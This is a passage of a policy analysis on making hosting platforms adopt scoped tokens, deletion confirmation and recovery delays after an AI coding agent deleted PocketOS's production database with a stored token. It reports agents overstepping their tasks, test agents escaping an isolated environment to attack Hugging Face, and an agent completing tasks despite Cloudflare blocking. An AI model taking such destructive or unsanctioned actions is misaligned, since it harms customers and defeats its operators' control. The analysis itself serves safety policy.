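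### The argument that customers should pay

The main argument against placing the duty on platforms is that the customer chose the agent and stored the token. Economics partly supports this argument, because the customer knows what the data is worth and can decide how much to spend on backups. If the platform paid for every deletion, some customers would take less care, and careful customers would pay higher prices to cover the careless ones' losses.

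Whether customers could prevent the loss more cheaply than the platform depends partly on how many customers it has. Suppose each could get the same protection with one hour of work a year, worth $100. A thousand customers would spend $100,000 in total, less than the platform's $300,000. But 5,000 customers would spend $500,000, so it would be cheaper for the platform to prevent the loss. The comparison also assumes that every customer knows about the danger, and Crane said he didn't.

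No single party is the cheapest avoider of the whole incident, because each controls different precautions. Only the customer can keep an old token out of the project folder, and the customer is best placed to decide whether to pay for a backup with another company. But Railway's customers couldn't create a token limited to managing domains or add a delay to deletions through the API. Railway could provide both controls to every customer at once. The economic argument therefore supports a duty on platforms to provide them, but not a duty to pay for every deletion by a customer's agent. Courts can also divide a loss between two careless parties, which would preserve the customer's reason to be careful.

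The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on risks from AI, applies similar reasoning to the companies that train the most powerful models. In support of a model bill on product liability, it argues that these companies control the design, training and testing but use contracts to push liability onto smaller businesses. That argument is reasonable for a model's tendency to overstep, but Qu and colleagues found that the same model overstepped far more often in some coding tools than in others. A rule that made only the model developer pay would therefore leave out the company that built the coding tool. Another of the institute's model bills would impose strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, but only for catastrophic harm, so it wouldn't cover one company's lost bookings.

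### The proposals in Congress

The current bills respond to a different kind of incident. In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a supposedly isolated environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). OpenAI and other companies later disclosed further intrusions.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, held a hearing on these attacks on 30 September. In Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), he argues that agents are products and that their makers should be responsible if they build agents recklessly. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he also wanted users to be liable for deploying them recklessly.

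The next day, Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. The bill would make anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law. According to MeriTalk, developers would face civil and criminal liability if they had reason to know that an agent could hack but failed to add reasonable safeguards. The bill had not become law by 9 November, when Dickinson Wright wrote that there was still no federal statute on liability for AI agents.

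A week after the Senate announcement, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act (press release, Targeted News Service). Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, developers would be responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. This standard is close to the strict liability that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, recommended at Hawley's hearing.

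| Proposal | Latest known stage | Who would be liable | Would it reach a platform that accepted a valid token? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Announced in October 2026 | Operators and developers of agents, for hacking | Probably not |
| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft, October 2026 | Developers, even if they took reasonable care | Probably not, unless the platform developed the agent |
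| AI LEAD Act | Introduced in September 2025 | Developers, and in some cases deployers | Probably not, unless the platform supplied the AI |
| Trump America AI Act | Discussion draft, March 2026 | Developers and deployers, for foreseeable harm | Probably not, unless the platform supplied or deployed the AI |

None of these proposals would clearly have helped PocketOS against Railway. The Hawley–Murphy bill covers hacking, but the agent used a valid token on PocketOS's own account. PocketOS was also the operator, so it would have been an odd claimant under a law that makes operators liable. The CLAIM Act might have helped the rental firms sue Anthropic or Cursor, depending on how the final text defines a developer. A platform that provides its own agent, as Replit does, would be more exposed to liability under that draft.

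The AI LEAD Act would let individuals and governments sue over harm from AI systems. According to a summary on the Senate Judiciary Committee's website, deployers would become liable if they substantially modify a system or intentionally misuse it. The bill doesn't prescribe particular safeguards, so companies could choose the cheapest precautions. That flexibility is one of the better arguments for liability, but it has no effect on companies that aren't liable.

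The Trump America AI Act, a draft by Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn, would give AI developers and deployers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Stone, a lawyer at Barnes & Thornburg. The loss of a production database is arguably foreseeable, but Railway neither developed nor deployed the outside agent that called its API.

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in July, is easily confused by name with the Hawley–Murphy bill, but its full title concerns access, gatekeepers and the transfer of data, not liability for an agent's mistakes.

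### Relying on lawsuits instead of rules

The White House prefers the threat of lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Bessent told a House committee that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. He was opposing an exemption for companies that develop AI models, so his remarks don't show what he would expect of a hosting platform.

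Existing law is probably not enough even for the attacks Bessent was discussing. Stanciuc reports that the hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to prove when an agent acts on its own. She quotes Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, who warned that agents could do things that would be crimes for a person, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

Ohm was more optimistic about civil claims. He told the Senate hearing that courts have long adapted ordinary liability principles to new situations, and that state law and the ban on unfair or deceptive business practices could both apply to AI. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), for example, a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims against an AI chatbot company to proceed, without deciding whether the company was liable.

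Two newer lawsuits may clarify how the law applies to agents. The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer fraud and unfair competition laws, and Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI is fighting the non-profit's claim. Neither case concerns a platform that carried out a customer's deletion request, so a win for either claimant would not settle whether such a platform is liable.

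### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including software used over the internet. It can also cover a digital service that a product needs to perform one of its functions. Claimants have to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Manufacturers can't exclude this liability by contract, so a cap like AWS's wouldn't protect them against such a claim.

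The directive doesn't help a business that loses its database, because only natural persons can claim. They can claim for destroyed or corrupted data only if they don't use it for professional purposes. PocketOS would fail on both grounds. A driver who lost a booking wouldn't have lost their own personal data, and the directive doesn't cover purely financial loss.

Somebody with a personal website would have a better chance. If an agent deleted family photographs from it, the owner could claim for the lost data, provided they could identify a defective product. The platform might answer that a valid token had authorised the deletion, and a court would have to decide whether people could reasonably expect more protection than a token check. According to the directive's recitals, deleted data isn't necessarily a loss if the owner can recover it for free, such as from a backup. A platform that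 kept deleted data for seven days could therefore reduce its liability, but only to customers with personal data.

The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. Businesses in the EU therefore still depend mainly on their contracts and on national law.

### Insurance

Standard US general liability policies are a poor fit for a deleted database because they don't count electronic data as tangible property. Since January 2026, US insurers have also been able to use standard wording that excludes claims related to generative AI. This exclusion matters less for deletions than for other kinds of harm.

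Cyber insurance is more promising, since it often pays for restoring data and for income lost while a system is down. But some policies cover only attacks or unauthorised access, and a deletion by an agent using its owner's valid token may count as neither. Other policies also cover accidental failures and employees' mistakes, which are much closer to what happened at PocketOS. Many policies exclude the first eight to twelve hours of an interruption, so they would pay for a two-day outage but not for one that ended within a four-hour recovery time objective.

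Some insurers have begun to cover AI errors specifically. In 2025, the start-up Armilla and underwriters at the Lloyd's of London insurance market launched a policy that pays for claims against a business when its AI tool performs badly. This could help a company such as PocketOS if its own customers sued, but whether an agent's deletion counts as poor performance would depend on the policy's wording.

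Insurance could also encourage safeguards. Many cyber insurers already require multi-factor authentication, and they could ask for narrow tokens and separate backups too. But these requirements would fall on the customer, who can't use narrow tokens if the platform doesn't offer them. An insurer that pays a claim can usually try to recover the money from whoever caused the loss, but it has no greater rights than its customer had. If the platform's contract limits the customer to $2,400, the insurer can't recover more than that from the platform.

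## Should these safeguards be mandatory?

Platforms should have to make narrowly scoped tokens the default and wait before permanently erasing deleted data, but the case for requiring a person to approve every deletion is weak. Liability puts little pressure on platforms while contracts cap what they pay, so the alternative is to mandate safeguards. A mandate could require a platform to offer a safeguard, turn it on by default, or prevent customers from turning it off. Many arguments for one of these requirements don't support the others.

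Crane addressed his demands to vendors, not legislators. Railway replied with changes to its product and did not argue against regulation. Using their views to argue about legislation therefore goes further than they did.

### Arguments for a rule

Before choosing a platform, customers can compare prices, but they can't easily tell what a token will be able to delete or whether their backups would survive. Crane wrote that most Railway customers with production data don't realise how exposed they are, though he had no way of knowing that. Microsoft, which has far more customers to observe, also wrote that many organisations were unaware of the features that would have protected their accounts.

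Disclosure might solve part of this problem without dictating anyone's design. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and Crane would have known what his token could do if the token page had labeled it more clearly. But to get a token limited to domains, he would have had to move his database to another company. The argument about information therefore supports a duty to publish recovery terms better than it supports a duty to redesign tokens.

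A second problem is that the people harmed may not be the platform's customers. Crane wrote that the failure reached people "who had no idea any of it was possible". Drivers waiting at a rental desk had not chosen Railway. A platform that counts only its own losses can reject a $300,000 safeguard even if it would prevent much larger losses overall.

Legislators could instead make PocketOS responsible for protecting the rental firms, as DORA makes banks responsible for protecting their customers. That would put the cost on the business that knows what its data is worth. But banks already have supervisors, while few regulators inspect a small software firm's backups. With a rule for platforms, regulating one company would cover thousands of such firms.

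Crane also argued that the platform has to build limits into its tokens and API, because an agent can ignore instructions. Aaron Rose of the security vendor Check Point told ITPro that an agent needs its own account, with the fewest permissions possible and a separate audit trail. Neither man asked for a law, but a customer can follow Rose's advice only on a platform that supports it.

Developers who disagreed with Crane replied that checks belong in the software that runs the agent, before it calls the API. Such checks can use the user's request as context and could catch the Prisma commands, but they don't restrict a broad token that another tool finds. Platforms therefore have a strong reason to limit tokens, but a weaker one to judge whether a deletion was part of the task.

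Crane's broadest complaint was that the industry adds agent features faster than it makes them safe. Railway published 24 product updates between 6 February and 16 July 2026. Eight have "agent" in the title, and none mentions token permissions. A week before the PocketOS deletion, Railway (2026) announced a command-line version of its agent that used the customer's token and could "do anything you can do and nothing more". Railway recommended this version for automated pipelines because it needed no extra credentials.

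Titles are a crude measure, and the same list includes Guardrails, undoable deletions and point-in-time recovery. Abdelwahab would also argue that better agent features make customers safer. He has a point, because the PocketOS agent used a token stored on disk, and Railway's MCP server makes such tokens unnecessary.

Competition can also produce safeguards. Snowflake's *Restricted Session Scope for agents (General availability)* (2026) announced a limit on permissions that applies only while an agent is active and never expands the user's own access. Heroku (2026), a hosting platform, extended detailed permissions for each application from enterprise customers to all teams. But an administrator has to set Snowflake's limit, and Heroku's announcement covers team members and doesn't mention tokens. Competition seems better at adding options than at changing the defaults.

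### Arguments against a rule

Many readers of Crane's account blamed him for letting an agent access a powerful credential. They argued that people who choose their tools and tokens should accept the results.

The best reply comes from Railway itself, where Abdelwahab wrote that many customers now arrive through an agent and have "a much wider range of experience than the platform was originally designed for". A platform that courts inexperienced customers can't reasonably rely on them to understand its permissions. Customers can still be held responsible for a broad token they knowingly chose, even if tokens are narrow by default.

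A more serious objection is that a mandate could burden small platforms more than large ones. *API token scopes* (Bieniek, 2023) describes the slow progress of scoped tokens at crates.io, the package registry for the Rust programming language. Around 2020, a contributor proposed limiting tokens to certain operations and packages. The team was too busy to accept the proposal until late 2022, then paused the work for other priorities. A legal deadline might have forced the team to drop something more urgent. Large companies can also spread the expense more easily. A cost of $300,000 a year comes to $300 per customer for a platform with 1,000 customers, but 30 cents per customer for one with a million.

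The case for a mandate depends on which safeguard it requires. Railway needed only days to extend its existing deletion delay to its API, whereas adding new permissions for every operation would take much longer. Legislators could exempt small platforms or give them more time, but a permanent exemption would leave the customers least able to negotiate better terms without protection.

Rules can also keep a design in use after engineers have found a better one. *After major attack*, from heise online, reports that in October 2025 npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, stopped letting package maintainers set up one-time codes from an authenticator app. It wanted them to use passkeys, which attackers can't intercept in the same way. A law requiring one-time codes would have hindered that change.

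A requirement doesn't have to prescribe the method, though. GitHub requires many developers to use two-factor authentication but lets them choose how, and people moved to better methods while the requirement stayed the same. According to GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024), the share using text messages fell by almost 25 per cent in about a year, and users registered nearly 1.4 million passkeys.

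Mandatory safeguards could also lead companies to aim to pass an audit instead of protecting data. A platform could offer 200 permissions that customers don't understand and call its tokens narrow. HackerNoon published a similar criticism of npm's new token limits, arguing that they followed modern practice but wouldn't have prevented past attacks. This criticism seems too strong, since heise online reports that the Shai-Hulud attack spread using the kind of tokens npm was retiring.

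Leaving safeguards to companies' judgement can also fail. Even Microsoft, which sells security products, relied on people to follow a written policy requiring multi-factor authentication on its own systems. It began enforcing that policy through software in response to an attack by the hacking group Midnight Blizzard. A mandatory rule is less likely to lead to empty compliance when it covers behaviour that anyone can test, such as whether a domain token can delete a volume.

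The last objection is that protected users may become careless. If they know that deletions are reversible, they might give an agent more access or keep no backup elsewhere. This is plausible, but none of the incident reports or agent tests measures it.

There is better evidence that restrictions send some people to less protected alternatives. Railway customers whose narrow tokens failed have switched to broader ones, and outbreakca had to ask, in *Project-token permission for service instance configuration mutations*, whether a project token could change a service's deployment settings at all. But few people seem to turn off a default that rarely gets in their way. Early on, Microsoft turned on basic protections called security defaults for more than 60,000 new organisations. Only a few hundred opted out, mostly to use a more advanced Microsoft feature.

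### How quickly platforms change voluntarily

If platforms fix these faults anyway, a rule adds cost for little benefit. The best evidence that they do is Railway, which announced delayed deletion for API requests seven days after the PocketOS incident and gave the incident as its reason.

The same fix also shows that an easy improvement can take months to arrive. Railway (2025) launched the 48-hour delay in August 2025, after admitting that deleting a volume had until then been final, but didn't extend the delay to its API for another eight months. Railway then made the change quickly, which suggests that technical difficulty wasn't the main obstacle. The similar loss eleven days before the one at PocketOS attracted no comparable publicity and led to no announced fix.

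Customers have waited much longer for better tokens. In *Add expiration for tokens*, an anonymous customer asked Railway around 2022 to let tokens expire after a chosen number of days. Railway marked the request "Planned" before May 2023. In about May 2025, bfkazmierczak asked in *Feature Request* for tokens that couldn't perform destructive actions and received no reply. Another customer later asked in mariocodesforfun's thread for a read-only token because of AI agents. Railway's API documentation of November 2026 describes neither an expiry setting nor a read-only option for the tokens that customers create in the dashboard.

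Other platforms have also added safeguards after an incident. Replit's *October 31, 2025* (2025) lists soft delete and restoration for databases, about three months after its agent deleted Lemkin's data. An attack prompted npm to retire long-lived tokens, even though a safer method, trusted publishing, had existed for years. Trusted publishing gives a build system a temporary credential for one job. PyPI, the Python package registry, introduced it in April 2023, but npm only added it in July 2025, according to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*.

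| Safeguard | Wait before a public incident | Result afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed deletion through Railway's API | Eight months after the dashboard had it | Arrived in a week |
| Railway tokens without destructive permissions | About a year after a customer's request | Still missing after seven months |
| Expiry dates for Railway tokens | About four years after a customer's request | Still missing after seven months |
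| Soft delete for Replit databases | Unknown | Arrived in about three months |
| Retirement of npm's long-lived tokens | More than two years after PyPI offered an alternative | Completed in about three months |
| Limited tokens at crates.io | About three years after the proposal | No incident prompted the change |

Publicity evidently speeds up a fix for the reported fault, but it has done much less to fix the underlying permissions, even on the same platform. Companies are also slow to learn from each other's incidents. Railway's API still lacked a delay six months after Replit had added one. Relying on incidents to prompt safeguards means that each platform may not act until one of its own customers is harmed.

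This is a small sample, and most of it concerns one company that had a well-known failure. DigitalOcean offered limits by operation in 2024, before any of the agent deletions discussed here. So platforms can change voluntarily without an incident, but customers can't count on them to do so.

### What happened when platforms imposed security defaults

GitHub, npm and Microsoft have all made customers adopt stricter security. Their experience shows how customers respond when they lose the choice, but not how platforms respond to a law, because in each case the platform wrote the requirement.

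GitHub announced in May 2022 that it would require developers who contribute code to use two-factor authentication, a second proof of identity besides a password. Enforcement began with small groups on 13 March 2023, as planned in GitHub's *Raising the bar for software security* (2023). Each group had 45 days to comply, according to McKay (2023). Nearly 95 per cent of the contributors selected that year complied, and the number of active contributors using two-factor authentication rose by 54 per cent.

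Requests for help with two-factor authentication fell by a third, although GitHub had expected them to rise. GitHub credits its preparation, which included asking users to check their setup after 28 days. This check helped 25 per cent of users to correct a mistake or replace a lost device, so a less careful launch might have locked many people out. The requirement was also harder for some users to meet. GitHub doesn't offer text-message codes in countries where it can't deliver them reliably, and some developers have no phone or can't install software on their computers.

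GitHub didn't apply the requirement to every user, and its report gives no figure for how many account thefts the requirement prevented. The report shows that requiring a safeguard can get users to adopt it without overwhelming a support team, but it doesn't show that the requirement made users safer.

The change at npm, which GitHub runs, is more relevant to agents because it concerned tokens. GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) warned in September that npm would retire its "classic" tokens by mid-November. GitHub's *npm security update* (2025) then set a deadline of 19 November. The tokens stopped working on 9 December, according to GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025). Login sessions now last two hours, and tokens that can publish packages last at most 90 days. New tokens last seven days by default.

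The transition disrupted existing tools and automated pipelines. GitHub temporarily restored an old part of the API after compatibility problems in November, mainly for people using early versions of Yarn, a program that installs packages. CircleCI published *npm is seeing error code E401 / 401 unauthorized from NPM registry* to tell customers how to repair automated pipelines that npm was rejecting. ApostropheCMS, which publishes many packages, warned readers of its *npm cheat sheet* to expect a new login every two hours. GitHub acknowledged that replacing tokens frequently is difficult for automated work.

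npm lets customers opt in to tokens that bypass two-factor authentication so their pipelines can keep running. In its announcements, GitHub doesn't report how many customers use these tokens or whether attacks have fallen.

Microsoft went further with Azure and began requiring multi-factor authentication for the web portal in October 2024. Microsoft says the requirement covered every customer organisation by March 2025. CRN's *Microsoft Details Phased Mandatory MFA Rollout For Azure Users* reported that enforcement for command-line tools and the API would follow in early 2025, but it began only in October 2025, and customers could then postpone it until July 2026. In November 2025, Microsoft nevertheless described the requirement as mandatory for all Azure users.

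In March 2026, AzureTest04 reported in *Question About Azure MFA Phase 2 Enforcement Behavior* that Azure still didn't prompt for a second factor when they opened the command-line tools. This may not have been a failure, because Microsoft explains that Phase 2 checks requests to create, change or delete something, but not requests to read. A person can therefore sign in without the second factor and get an error only when they try to make a change.

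Azure customers can't opt out permanently, and even test environments and emergency accounts have to comply. But the requirement doesn't apply to Microsoft's government clouds or to workload identities, the accounts that organisations create for software. Programs that sign in with a person's stored password stop working, and Microsoft tells customers to move them to workload identities.

Microsoft says multi-factor authentication can block more than 99.2 per cent of account takeover attacks, but that figure doesn't measure the effect of Azure's requirement to use it. The best available measurement is for security defaults, which customers can turn off. More than 30 million organisations had them by 2022, and Microsoft reported that those organisations had 80 per cent fewer compromised accounts than its customers overall.

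Security defaults may not have caused all of that difference. Organisations created before October 2019 didn't get the protections automatically, so the comparison is partly between newer and older customers. But most organisations left the protections on, which suggests that a good default can reach far more people than an optional feature, even if customers are allowed to turn the default off.

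| Requirement | Adoption | Problems | Who or what escapes it | Measured security effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub two-factor authentication | Nearly 95% of contributors selected in 2023 | Harder for users without suitable devices | Users GitHub hasn't selected | None reported |
| Retirement of npm's classic tokens | All classic tokens stopped working | Failed pipelines and frequent logins | Tokens set to bypass two-factor authentication | None reported |
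| Azure multi-factor authentication | Every organisation for the web portal, with later enforcement for the API | Programs that use stored passwords stop working | Workload identities and government clouds | None reported for the requirement itself |
| Microsoft security defaults | More than 30 million organisations | A few hundred early opt-outs | Anyone who turns them off | 80% fewer compromises, possibly for other reasons |

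These measures are designed to stop thieves, so their security benefits are weak evidence that they would prevent honest mistakes by agents. An agent can still delete the wrong database if it works in a session where its user has already passed Azure's check, or if it uses a workload identity, which is exempt from the check. The exemptions that keep automation running also cover many of the credentials that agents use.

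Short token lifetimes are more relevant. Abdelwahab called the token in the PocketOS case "long-lived", so with a seven-day default like npm's, it might have expired before the agent found it. Azure shows that a hosting platform can apply stricter checks to API requests that change something than to those that only read.

### The case for each safeguard

The case for a rule is strongest for scoped credentials. Customers can't create missing permissions themselves, and Railway hasn't added them despite years of requests. Other companies already sell scoped credentials, so platforms wouldn't have to invent them. Microsoft's experience with security defaults also suggests that most customers would keep a sensible default if they could choose broader access when they needed it.

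The main difficulty would be tokens already in use. Disabling them all, as npm did, would break some pipelines, while leaving them active, as Supabase has, would keep working tokens in files where agents can find them. Expiring them gradually would disrupt customers less, and smaller platforms would need time to divide their permissions properly. These problems justify a long transition, but they don't justify leaving the choice to each platform. Banning broad tokens would be excessive, because some administrators need them.

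The case for compulsory confirmation is much weaker. None of these precedents required a person to approve individual operations, and Azure's check confirms who signed in, not what they want to delete. Approval fatigue and stalled pipelines could cancel out much of the benefit. Confirmation designs are also still changing, so the objection that a mandate would freeze the technology is stronger here than for tokens.

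Once platforms delay deletions, approval matters mainly when someone wants to skip the delay. It would be reasonable to require platforms to offer an out-of-band check for that case. But a rule that every customer must use one should wait until someone has measured how carefully people review rare requests about their own data.

A short compulsory delay before deletion becomes permanent is the easiest recovery requirement to justify, because it needs no approver and disrupts few scripts. Railway and Replit added delays voluntarily, so a rule would most help customers of platforms that still keep no deleted data by default, such as Supabase and Akamai. The rule would need an exception for data that the customer must erase immediately.

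Platforms should also have to publish their recovery terms, because customers can't safely discover them by experiment. Requiring every platform to meet the same recovery time is harder to justify. Recovering data within four hours at any time of day requires engineers on call, which a large provider already has and a small one may not be able to afford. A small platform should be allowed to take three days if customers know this early enough to keep a copy elsewhere.

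## What would a workable rule say, and how could compliance be checked?

A workable rule would cover every request to a platform's API, whether it came from an agent, a script or a person, and would define a destructive operation as one that the customer can't undo. An auditor could check compliance with most of the rule by opening an ordinary account, deleting a database and trying to restore it.

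### Telling an agent from a script

A rule that covered only agents would need a reliable way to recognise them. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) describes a classifier that distinguished six kinds of web agent from each other, from people and from ordinary crawlers with 100 per cent accuracy. It used the timing of requests, technical details of the connection and the way each visitor used the page. But this was an experiment, and after only three requests the classifier's F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, was a little over 60 per cent. The PocketOS agent deleted the volume with one request, and an API request involves no clicks or scrolling to analyse.

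Identifying agents is hard even for a company monitoring its own computers, though it can see much more than a platform can. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) points out that agents edit files, install packages and open encrypted connections, as developers do all day. A working agent can be a few dozen lines of Python that run for a few seconds. Scripts can also be mistaken for agents if they use tools built for agents, according to *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026).

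Agents could identify themselves by signing their requests, but *FP-Agent* (2026) concludes that platforms would still have to detect the ones that don't. It also tested the blocking tools of Cloudflare, which filters web traffic, and found that they blocked some requests from ChatGPT's agent but the agent still completed its tasks. AWS adds labels that callers can't forge, but only to requests that come through its own MCP servers.

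The rule should cover all callers, and any exemption should depend on what the request would delete. If agents faced stricter rules than scripts, a customer tired of approval requests could tell the agent to write a script. Waiting for better ways to detect agents would also take time, since Biometric Update reports that NIST is still looking for baseline requirements for distinguishing agents from people.

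### What counts as destructive

A fixed list of operations is easy for developers to follow, but it soon has gaps. For example, a list that includes deleting a volume on Railway might omit wiping one, which also destroys the backups, or turning off point-in-time recovery, which deletes the archive.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) treats an unlabelled tool as destructive by default. A rule should copy that default, but it shouldn't rely on the tool's author to choose the label. MCP's guidance suggests asking whether a proposed label is "a hint or a contract". If the label is useful only when it is true, the check belongs in the authorisation system or another layer that can enforce it.

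A reversibility test would also cover new operations. An operation would be destructive if it removes or overwrites data, unless the customer can fully restore that data for at least seven days afterwards.

| Operation | Destructive under this test? |
|---|---|
| Deleting a volume that stays restorable for seven days | No |
| Deleting a volume that stays restorable for 48 hours | Yes |
| Wiping a volume along with its backups | Yes |
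| Permanently deleting a volume during its waiting period | Yes |
| Removing a custom domain | No, because the customer can add it again |

The test misses some harmful operations, such as removing a domain, which can take a website offline. Token limits have to cover these. The test also has to exclude commands inside a database, or every row update would count as destructive.

Developers need to know in advance how a platform will treat a command. Each platform could apply the test to its own operations and publish the resulting list. Any operation not on the list would count as destructive. This would give platforms a reason to make operations reversible, because reversible operations could run without approval.

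### Which platforms the rule should cover

NIS2 exempts most companies with fewer than 50 staff, but a small team can host thousands of databases, so the number of customer databases would be a better threshold for this rule than headcount. A threshold based on the type of data would be hard to apply, since a platform usually doesn't know what its customers store and shouldn't have to read their files to find out.

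Crane wanted his five safeguards in place before a vendor marketed agent integrations. A regulator could check whether a vendor markets them by reading its website. But the agent in his case used Railway's general API, not its MCP server, and a platform could escape the rule by removing the advertising without changing its API.

The rule should apply to any company that stores data for customers and lets them delete it through an API. This would include a platform that rents its servers from a larger cloud, but not software that customers run on their own machines. Small platforms may need extra time to comply, but those that advertise connections for agents have a weaker case for an extension, since they are inviting the requests that the rule is meant to make safer.

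### How a customer could opt out

Some customers will have good reasons to refuse a safeguard, such as already having a tested, separate backup system. Microsoft's requirement for multi-factor authentication on Azure is a useful model for recording their choice, although Microsoft only lets customers postpone the requirement. To postpone it, an administrator with elevated access had to choose a new start date separately for each tenant (a customer organisation's account). Once enforcement had begun, an administrator could ask support to lift it temporarily.

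The rule could similarly let a named person opt out of delayed deletion for particular resources, for no more than a year. An ordinary token shouldn't be able to create or extend the opt-out, since an agent could then opt out on its owner's behalf. A sentence in the terms of service shouldn't count as an opt-out either.

The platform would record who opted out, which resources the opt-out covers, when it ends and what warning the customer was shown. *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, an opinion piece in Biometric Update, recommends that a record of approval state what the person saw. What the customer saw matters just as much when they give up a protection. In a dispute, a platform that couldn't produce the record would have to treat the customer as protected.

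### Six forms the obligation could take

Legislators could require a specific feature, an outcome or only disclosure. They could also make compliance voluntary and reward it through public procurement, certification or a safe harbour, which is a legal defence for companies that follow a recognised standard.

| Form | Scoped credentials | Confirmation | Recovery commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed feature | Tokens with specified limits | An approval step with a specified design | A fixed waiting period |
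| Required outcome | A token for one job can't do another | No token can destroy data by itself | Deleted data comes back within a set time |
| Disclosure | A list of each token's powers | A list of operations that run without approval | Published retention and restoration times |
| Procurement | Limits on platforms that sell to government | Approval for government data, and perhaps for everyone's | Recovery terms in government contracts |
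| Certification | An auditor tests the permissions | An auditor tries to bypass the approval | An auditor restores deleted data |
| Safe harbour | A defence for platforms with narrow defaults | A defence for platforms that offer approval | A defence for platforms that meet their published times |

EU payment law is the closest working example of a prescribed confirmation. Since 2019, banks have had to check most online payments with two independent factors. The approval is valid only for the amount and recipient the payer saw. Similarly, an approval to delete one volume shouldn't cover another. In 2024, the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank reported that card fraud rates were about ten times higher when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where the check may not apply. Cross-border payments may also be riskier for other reasons, so the check probably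 doesn't explain the whole difference.

The UK's operational resilience rules require banks to set a maximum tolerable disruption for each important service and, since March 2025, to be able to stay within it. Parliament's Treasury Committee counted at least 803 hours of unplanned outages at nine large banks and building societies between January 2023 and February 2025. Those outages came before the March 2025 deadline, so they provide a baseline for judging the rule but no evidence that it works. A similar rule for platforms would specify the outcome and leave engineers free to choose the method.

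The best-studied disclosure rules are the US state laws that require companies to tell people about data breaches. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti estimated in 2011 that these laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by about 6 per cent. A similar duty for platforms would have warned Crane about his token but would not have given him a narrower one.

The US government uses procurement to set security conditions through FedRAMP, its programme for approving cloud services. The Government Accountability Office found that 24 agencies increased their authorisations under FedRAMP from 390 to 926 between June 2017 and July 2019, although 15 of them didn't always use it. These figures measure uptake rather than security. An opinion piece in FedScoop argues that NIST's September guidance on tokens should affect how federal contractors design their systems from the start.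 A hosting company with no government customers could ignore procurement conditions.

Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies that an organisation has basic security controls. The government reports that organisations with those controls make 92 per cent fewer insurance claims, but organisations that seek a certificate may have been more careful to begin with. Certification would suit platforms' deletion safeguards because customers can't easily test them before they buy.

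In 2018 Ohio introduced a safe harbour that gives companies a defence against certain lawsuits after a data breach if they followed a recognised security framework. There is little evidence on whether it changed what companies do. A similar safe harbour would probably have a weak effect on hosting platforms, because a platform whose contract already caps a claim at $2,400 gains little from another defence. Legislators would have to restrict those caps before the safe harbour made much difference to platforms.

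These forms suit different safeguards. Token limits are understood well enough to prescribe. A minimum period for undoing a deletion can be set as an outcome, which each platform can reach in its own way. Disclosure suits restoration times better, because they vary too much to set in law. Buyers could test an approval design through procurement before anyone made it compulsory.

### Three model clauses

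The clauses below are illustrations and don't come from any bill. They use the reversibility test above to define "destructive".

For example, a rule on scoped credentials could require platforms to let customers limit each token by operation, resource, environment and duration. A token would permit only what the customer selected. If the customer selected no operations, the token would be read-only.

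> **Illustrative confirmation rule.** A platform must offer a setting under which its servers hold every destructive request until a person approves that exact request through a channel the requesting software cannot use. An unapproved request expires without taking effect.

A recovery rule could, for example, require a platform to keep deleted resources and their backups restorable for seven days, even if the customer's own token deleted them. No one could shorten this period with a token alone. The platform would also have to publish how much recent data a customer may lose and how long restoration takes, counted from when the customer reports the deletion.

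A customer could exempt a resource from the confirmation and recovery clauses by marking it as temporary when creating it. The exemption would end after seven days, because a test database can become a production one without anyone updating the mark. An agent couldn't exempt an existing resource by adding the mark before deleting it.

| Clause | PocketOS | A pipeline that deletes test databases every night |
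|---|---|---|
| Scoped credentials | The platform refuses the deletion, because Crane selected only domain operations | Works with a token that can create and delete databases in the test environment |
| Confirmation | Not needed for the deletion, which Crane can undo. If the setting is on, a request to erase the volume early waits for him | No approval needed, because the databases are temporary |
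| Recovery commitment | Crane restores the volume and its backups | The databases disappear immediately |

Two of the clauses would each have protected PocketOS on its own. If Crane had deliberately chosen a broad token, the agent could still have deleted the volume and taken the service down, but he noticed the deletion within minutes and could have restored the volume himself.

The default in the scoped-credentials clause matters because few people turn on optional limits. According to Model Context Protocol, about 17 per cent of users enable the read-only mode in GitHub's MCP server. Some of the others need to make changes, but probably not all of them do.

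The pipeline's owner would have to mark its temporary databases as temporary. If the owner forgot to do this for 50 databases a night, 350 of them would be in storage at any time. At two gigabytes each and Railway's bucket price of $0.015 per gigabyte, storing them would cost $10.50 a month.

Old tokens and scripts need a transition period. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Enta Authentication Best Practice* warned its teams that Azure's multi-factor authentication requirement would affect service accounts without it from April 2026. Microsoft let customers assess the effect with an audit mode before enforcement began. A platform could likewise spend several months reporting which requests the new limits would block, then start blocking them.

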